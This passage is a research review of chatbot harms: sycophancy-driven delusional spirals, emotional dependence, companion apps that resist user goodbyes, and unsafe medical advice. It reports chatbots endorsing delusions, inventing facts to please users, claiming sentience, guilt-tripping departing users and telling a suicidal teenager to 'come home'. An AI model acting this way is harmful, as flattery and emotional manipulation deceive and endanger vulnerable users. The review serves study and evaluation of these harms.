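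Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations, disorganised thinking and trouble coping with daily life. Newspapers often call cases like Torres's "AI psychosis". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom, not a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established illness and that the cases so far cannot show that chatbots cause it. "AI-associated delusions" means only that someone had delusions while using a chatbot, whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first.

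### A model of the spiral

In a delusional spiral, the user and the chatbot strengthen a false belief in each other's messages. Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether this could happen to someone who reasons well. They built a mathematical model of a user who is unsure which of two views is right, for example that vaccines are safe (true in the model) or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

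1. The user states one of the views. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts at random. Each favours the true view with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. If vaccines really were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
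4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

A fact that supports the false view is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if that view is right as if it is wrong (3/5 ÷ 2/5), so each one multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, or odds of 1:1, one supporting fact takes her to 1.5:1 (60%). Once she has seen twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130:1, and she is more than 99% sure.

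| Confirmations minus contradictions | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 92% | 10% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 57% |
| 23 | 99.99% | 99.1% |

Chandra and colleagues started their user at 50% belief in the idea. The last column shows that she would need about twice as many confirmations for an idea she first thought outlandish.

Each level of sycophancy was tested in 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds. A conversation counted as a spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (the model's parameters imply a chance below (2/3)¹², or 0.8%). With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, they occurred in half the conversations, because the user received no real information and became certain of the view she had voiced first. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic,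 spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented them to please the user.

### True facts and warned users

Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the problem without ending it. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two true facts will support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. When she voices the true view, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot has to report a fact against it only 16% of the time. If her confidence in the false view is q, the chance that the next message supports it is therefore:

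0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This exceeds one half once q passes about 71%. Above that, each message is more likely to deepen her error than to correct it, even though every statement is true. She is misled because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to ignore it. This user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than to one that made things up, probably because bias is harder to detect when the chatbot selects facts than when it invents them. Real users also carry on despite their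 doubts. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

In the model, the user gets all her evidence from the chatbot and can't ask a friend, read a newspaper or lose interest. The researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily, so the results do not predict how many real users will be misled. The model also leaves out the defining feature of a delusion, which is that the person holds on to the belief against the evidence. The simulated user revises her belief after every message. The model therefore explains how a reasonable person could become very sure of something false, which may be only the first stage of what happened to Torres.

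### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats that the researchers could match to a model were with GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

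The researchers read the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash then checked every message against the codes, using the three previous messages as context.

| Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of users' messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbots' messages |
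| Chatbot describes the user or their ideas as hugely important | 37.5% of chatbots' messages |
| Chatbot sums up what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbots' messages |
| Chatbot says that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbots' messages |

One chatbot told a user that their insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of a character.

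Moore and colleagues report some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That figure overstates the danger because they count summaries as sycophancy, and a summary is often just polite. The coding is also imprecise. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa was 0.57, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61.

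Conversations lasted more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, but the people most absorbed in the chat may also have been the most likely to declare their love. The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion, so they have no comparison group and cannot tell whether chatbots flatter other heavy users just as much.

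### Reports of harm and health records

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project through a web form. The people affected wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. In 58 of these the delusions were grandiose, in 35 the person felt persecuted, and in 47 they believed that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 accounts, more than half mentioned social isolation, a third a broken relationship and about one in six a lost job.

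The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 cases. It may have done so in the others without the writer mentioning it. Delusions are also hard to identify from a short account, and the paired raters at first agreed on whether there was one in only 71% of cases.

Only 86 accounts included a date for when the harm began, and most fell between April and September 2025. The timing fits the GPT-4o update and ChatGPT's new ability to remember earlier chats, which OpenAI introduced that April. But the number of users was also growing, and press coverage may have prompted people harmed in that period to come forward.

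Neither study can show how common such delusions are, because people joined by reporting harm. The studies are also not independent of each other, since both relied heavily on the same support group.

Health records come closer to an answer because the patients did not volunteer for a study of chatbots. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* is a Danish study of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. PsyPost reports that a search for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed. These included 11 with worsened delusions, or about 1 in 4,900 of all the patients. The true figure is probably higher, because doctors who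 never ask about chatbots will not write about them.

The Danish figures apply only to people already in psychiatric care, and they rest on what doctors happened to notice. To establish cause, researchers would need to record chatbot use before people fall ill, follow a large population for years and compare similar people who used chatbots differently. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, already advises anyone with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious about using chatbots.

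### Illness that was already there

Some researchers suspect that chatbots mostly give existing illness a new subject. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025), Carlbring and Andersson stress that delusions take their content from the surrounding culture. Radio and television also appeared in people's delusions without necessarily causing them. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026), Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a man of 19 who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. Medication was not helping him much at the time. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

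Many chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose that 1 person in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year. Among 900 million users, that would be 180,000 people. Some would have no psychiatric history, and many would talk to a chatbot about their new beliefs.

The accounts collected by Morrin and colleagues give some support to the idea that some users were already vulnerable. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% reported a psychotic disorder. (The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses.) Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that such vulnerabilities combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. If so, illness and the chatbot could both contribute, since a chatbot could make an existing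 delusion firmer or longer-lasting.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such an effect in logs from 19 users, drawn largely from the same collection. They compared a statistical model in which the chatbot only echoed the user's delusions with one in which it also influenced what the user wrote next. The second model fitted the logs far better. The chatbot's recent messages helped to predict whether the user would express a delusion, even after allowing for the user's own earlier messages.

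The researchers then estimated how long each kind of influence lasted and how much it had built up, on average, over the logs.

| Influence of delusional messages | Turns until it halves | Average increase in the odds of another delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 times |

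The user's messages had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages built up the most. A language model predicts each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one delusional answer makes the next more likely. The chatbot therefore tends to prolong delusional exchanges that the user started. Mehta and colleagues suggest that this could turn a passing odd idea, which is fairly common in healthy people, into one that preoccupies the user.

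However, prediction is weaker evidence than an experiment. If a user's illness was getting worse for other reasons, both sides of the conversation could have become more delusional without the chatbot affecting the user. The labels were also rough, since human raters disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional.

### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can replay a recorded delusional spiral to a new chatbot without putting anyone at risk. For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 passages of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users. They gave a newer model the conversation up to and including each of the user's messages and asked it for the next reply. The earlier replies in the conversation were always the original chatbot's, so the newer model's answers never changed its course.

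A judge model, GPT-5.1, scored each reply from 0 to 10 on a chosen behaviour, and the researchers counted the behaviour as present if the score was above a fixed cut-off. The test covers 16 behaviours, three of which appear here.

| | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
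| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 32.1% | 40.8% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but GPT-4o had been worse than its predecessor on delusions, so newer models are not always safer. Larger models are not always safer either. When a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, the small GPT-5.4 Mini explained that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the full GPT-5.4 replied as if the user had succeeded.

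The original replies look so bad partly because the researchers picked passages where the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of these replies, but it did much better when it answered the same messages again. The original product may also have had instructions and memories that the test leaves out, in which case the test understates the risk. Companies have since released newer models, which may score quite differently.

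The same study gives the most direct evidence that conversation length matters. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on some passages with more of the earlier conversation included. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, and delusional behaviour also became more common. Part of the rise could come from the chatbot's own earlier replies, so the researchers adjusted for how often it had already shown the behaviour. Each 100 extra messages still added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusional behaviour and 6 to the rate of expressions of attachment.

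This comparison is imperfect because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and long conversations may differ from short ones in other ways. The extra text also contains more of the user's delusional statements, so its content may matter as much as its length.

### Reality checks

Because flatly contradicting a delusion often fails, clinicians try to acknowledge the person's distress without agreeing with the belief, and then steer them towards help. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested whether chatbots do the same. A language model played 30 invented users, based on 40 reported cases, who became steadily more distressed over 16 turns. Each deluded user had a counterpart who was just as distressed but not deluded.

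GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users, compared with 41% to 61% for four openly available models. The weaker models usually recognised users' distress when the researchers asked them to assess it, but didn't act on it. During the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users towards help in 37% of its replies, but in only 8% when the user was also deluded.

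The researchers then tried several remedies on the four weaker models. Asking the model to assess the user's distress before replying reduced harmful answers to users without delusions, but not to deluded users. The only method that significantly reduced agreement with delusions was asking the model to check for them and then write itself advice on how to reply. This method depends on the model detecting the delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed.

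Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in *DelusionEval*, where it endorsed delusions in 11.9% of the relevant replies. The tests differ in several ways, but one probable reason is that the replayed conversations already contained another chatbot's encouragement. In the simulation, Claude had only its own, more careful replies to stay consistent with. Developers should therefore test whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply as well as whether it avoids giving one.

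### Fresh starts and limits on memory

If a chatbot's earlier replies keep a delusion going, starting a new conversation without them should help. No experiment described here has tested this on users. A limit on conversation length would not affect most chats, because the median conversation in the 19 users' logs had only 14 messages, although the average was 82 because a few were very long. But it would interrupt people working on long, harmless projects.

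Determined users can undo the benefit of starting a new conversation. One user had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations. A memory feature could carry the same material over automatically. Summaries are also risky. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation before each reply, the models less often referred deluded and distressed users to help and tended to confirm delusions more. Companies that summarise old chats should check that the summaries don't keep the delusion and leave out the user's doubts.

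### Claims of sentience

Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic attachment to users. In the logs, users often came to believe the chatbot was conscious before they developed other delusions, which is a good reason to try this. But the researchers did not test whether a ban would have prevented those delusions.

Role-play makes such a rule hard to apply. In *DelusionEval*, one model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that it could be alive within the story. The user wanted to travel the world spreading the model's message, and the model replied that this was the mission it was born for. A chatbot could leave the story at that point and ask whether the user really plans to go. A denial alone may not be enough, because a deluded user can fit it into the delusion. One user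 decided that programmers had forced the chatbot to deny being evil.

### Referral to people

Many of the 19 users went through repeated crises while chatting, which suggests a helpline number is not enough for everyone. Moore and colleagues propose that trained crisis workers could review flagged chats and join the conversation. This would need far more accurate software than the researchers had, and users would have to accept that a stranger might read their messages. Mehta and colleagues say their classifier is unsuitable for diagnosing people, screening the public or automatically restricting accounts.

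A patient's existing doctors can intervene less intrusively. *Substance-induced manic psychosis* recommends asking patients which chatbots they use, how often and what for. If the risk justifies it, the doctor and patient could agree on a plan to restrict chatbot access while the patient is acutely ill.

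## Emotional attachment and dependence

Most people who grow fond of a chatbot have no delusions about it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that a third had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Far more used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT than apps built for companionship.

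Attachment to a chatbot is not harmful in itself, but it becomes emotional dependence when someone relies on the chatbot for comfort or company and finds it hard to cut back, or when the chatbot takes the place of other relationships.

### How attachment forms

Some causes of emotional attachment are in the chatbot's language. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) describes cues that lead people to treat a chatbot as a person, including the word "I", claims to think or feel, expressions of sympathy, small talk, and hesitations such as "um" in a synthetic voice. A chatbot that writes "I had pasta last night too, and I missed you" uses several of these cues at once. Designers choose some of them, and the model learns others from the human writing it was trained on.

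*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) distinguishes signs of personhood, such as a chatbot saying "I'm sad", from relational cues, such as "I'm your best friend", which present the chatbot as having a relationship with the teenager.

A chatbot is also available at any hour and needs nothing in return, while friends are slower, less predictable and busy with troubles of their own. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who could speak freely because there was "no real person in the conversation who could judge me". The same paper found that some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or starting a relationship offline.

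Companies can profit from users' emotional attachment, because companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extra features and sometimes advertising, and generally do better when people stay longer and keep coming back. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that this business model strengthens a habit that can begin by accident, when someone who uses a chatbot for ordinary tasks finds it comforting.

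### A trial of sociable and distant chatbots

Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make it more sociable or subtracted to make it more distant. This let them adjust how sociable it was by degrees. The sociable versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user. The distant ones were cold and formal.

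The 2,028 adults each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the sociable versions with the distant ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
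| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional health after a month | no difference |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

In the first conversation, people found the sociable chatbots 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. A company that trains its model on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a sociable manner later on. Yet sadness at parting, a sign of attachment, rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

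Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence forming. They found it in 23% of participants, but about a quarter would fit the pattern if both ratings drifted up or down at random, so the comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a sociable chatbot instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern. When the sociable chatbot also discussed personal matters, it was about one more for every 11. The pattern does not amount to a diagnosis of addiction, and the average participant was no worse off with a sociable chatbot.

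### Voice and memory

In the best-known trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject the participant liked.

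The assigned features made little difference. With time spent held constant, people in the voice groups scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.07 to 0.11 lower on emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) than those who typed. People who had personal conversations scored slightly higher on loneliness (by 0.03) but lower on dependence (by 0.06) than those who had open-ended ones. The expressive voice did no worse than the neutral one, so making a product more human-like does not always increase dependence.

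Even these small benefits of voice are uncertain, because they come from a comparison that holds usage time constant. People in the voice groups chatted for longer, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. If voice harmed people by leading them to chat for longer, the comparison leaves out that harm and makes voice look better than it was.

A chatbot's memory of the user had little effect on most measures in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though it seems an obvious cause of attachment. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day, whether or not it remembered them. The number of personal details they revealed rose somewhat faster when the chatbot had a memory. Neither trial can show the effect of a memory that builds up over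 years.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Fang and colleagues' most quoted finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers did not assign anyone to chat for longer. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

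Following people for longer has not settled whether chatbot use makes people lonelier or loneliness leads them to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted more isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected instead predicted increased use.

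Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Chatbots may have displaced time with other people, but the researchers measured all three factors at the same time, so low well-being could equally have led people to withdraw and chat more.

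Taking the chatbot away is a stronger test. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. The two-week group met more people in person, and their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more, a small effect. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General mood did not change.

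Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants reported asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. So a chatbot may reduce human contact even when the user isn't attached to it. The experiment has two weaknesses. Participants knew they were giving something up and may have expected to benefit, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

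Chatbots may also change what people expect of each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their real social interactions. They became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but it is hard to say why because the trial had no chatbot-free group.

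### Who benefits, and for how long

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study in which people talked to a chatbot every day and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. The average rating fell by about 7.6 points, from 36.6 before a conversation. The relief generally shrank as the week went on.

Studies that look for lasting change mostly find none. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal each day. After two weeks, only those who texted a person were less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot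 Use* (2025), people used the companion app Replika or played word games for 21 days, and the two groups' social health did not differ overall. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, adds that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

These results are compatible, because a conversation can lift someone's spirits for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. The benefit may also be greater for people with few alternatives, such as a housebound widower, than for new students, who are surrounded by potential friends. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that older adults who used chatbots for company were less lonely, especially if they had little human contact. Among these users, those who depended more on the chatbots were lonelier.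 A survey at one point in time can't show whether the chatbots helped, but it suggests that researchers should measure company and dependence separately.

### Apps that discourage users from leaving

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to prolong the conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

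| App | Replies using a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the user feel responsible for the companion's distress, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion grabbing the user's arm. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can operate without these tactics.

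To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the reply each participant received, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
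| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed out of curiosity after the last reply and partly out of anger after the others, not because they were enjoying themselves. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

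Keeping a user for an extra minute or so is a minor harm, and it is impossible to tell from a single session whether these tactics create dependence. They matter more if a lonely user encounters them every night. Market pressure may not remove the most effective tactic, which is hinting at "one more thing". In a further experiment, that hint made people no more inclined to abandon the app than a neutral goodbye did, whereas clinging and coercive replies made them more inclined to leave.

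### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. He had grown especially attached to one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Her lawsuit described his romantic and sexual conversations with chatbots and how he withdrew from his family and activities. He had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. It urged him not to hurt himself in an earlier exchange, but in their last one it asked him to "come home" to it.

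In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the child's death. The record does show that the child confided in the chatbot while in danger, and that it stayed in character.

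Character.AI added a separate model for teenagers and a notice that appears after an hour of use. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use the service for other things, such as making stories. How well the rule works depends on how accurately the company can identify users under 18.

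### Losing a companion

A company can also hurt attached users by taking the chatbot away or changing it. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described something like grief. A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning". Another user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), felt that their companion, Rui, no longer existed without GPT-4o.

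OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it in early 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). These comments came from people who chose to post, so they cannot show how many users suffered or for how long. Some only complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly. Still, many of the delusional conversations described earlier were with GPT-4o, so keeping it for attached users would also have harmed people.

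### Reducing dependence

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the best support for making chatbots less human-like. People who used the distant versions grew less attached, found the chatbot just as helpful and were no worse off after a month. But people grew most attached to the moderately sociable version and found the most sociable one off-putting. A company that tones down a very affectionate companion could therefore make it more attractive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to the level of sociability that produced the most attachment.

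A narrower rule would forbid chatbots from claiming to have feelings. This is reasonable for the sake of honesty, and the sociable versions did leave people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. But those versions also showed humour, warmth and curiosity about the user, so we cannot tell from the trial how much removing the claims alone would help.

Even less evidence supports prompting users to turn to other people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, an automatic classifier labelled 23% of the text chatbot's messages as mentioning the value of human connection, more than in either voice group, yet the people who typed were slightly lonelier and more dependent. The researchers did not vary the reminders themselves, so this is not a fair test, but it is a reason to doubt that general reminders are enough. A specific suggestion, such as asking a colleague who has done the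 job before, might work better. Zhao and colleagues found that some people did this unprompted once they had no chatbot to ask.

Break reminders probably miss much of the problem. Participants in the British trial became more attached with five to ten minutes of use a day, so a notice after an hour would not have reached them. In the experiment on giving up AI, people who had used it longer each day did not benefit more. Reminders may still help someone who loses track of time at night, as long as the company doesn't count their return as a success. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes keeping emotional support out of measures of engagement.

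A clean exit, where the chatbot says goodbye and stops when the user wants to leave, is the easiest protection to justify because nobody loses anything they wanted. Outsiders can check an app for this in an afternoon using De Freitas and colleagues' method, which needs no access to the company's records.

Retiring a model takes more care. A company could give several months' notice, let people try the replacement while the old model still runs, and let them save their conversations. It could also offer a last conversation. When Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month, 44% did. Of those, only 2% to 3.5% felt worse afterwards with most versions of the chatbot, but 15.8% did with the coldest version. However, these people had used their chatbot for four weeks and knew from the start when they would have to stop.

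## Unsafe medical advice and replies to people in crisis

Many people who feel no attachment to a chatbot still ask it about their health, and some act on the answer without checking it. The exchange about OxyContin and alcohol described earlier comes from an early study of this risk, *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018). Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 people medical problems to solve with the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, then asked what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each decision could cause.

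Participants reached a decision in 168 of 394 tasks. Of these, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have killed someone. The researchers deliberately set hard tasks, so the percentages don't measure how dangerous the assistants were in everyday use.

Siri answered most often and also led to the most potentially harmful decisions. It failed on 22% of its tasks and led to 27 such decisions, while Alexa failed on 92% and led to two. Participants trusted Siri most, partly because it showed them websites to choose from.

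Users often contributed to the errors. Most commonly, they left out a detail and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. One task described an elderly man who clutched his chest and collapsed. Siri misheard the participant's first question, so the participant asked what to do when someone falls down and got first aid advice for a fall.

### Why medical knowledge is not enough

Today's chatbots understand such questions far better, but users can still draw the wrong conclusions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being ill, based on written scenarios. Participants named the conditions they might have and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or whatever they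 would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

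The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for the participants without a chatbot as for those with one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, which was only 43% of the time overall.

Part of the loss came from users leaving out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would ask for the missing details. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that a language model is poorly prepared to do this because its initial training teaches it to continue the text it has, not to identify what is missing.

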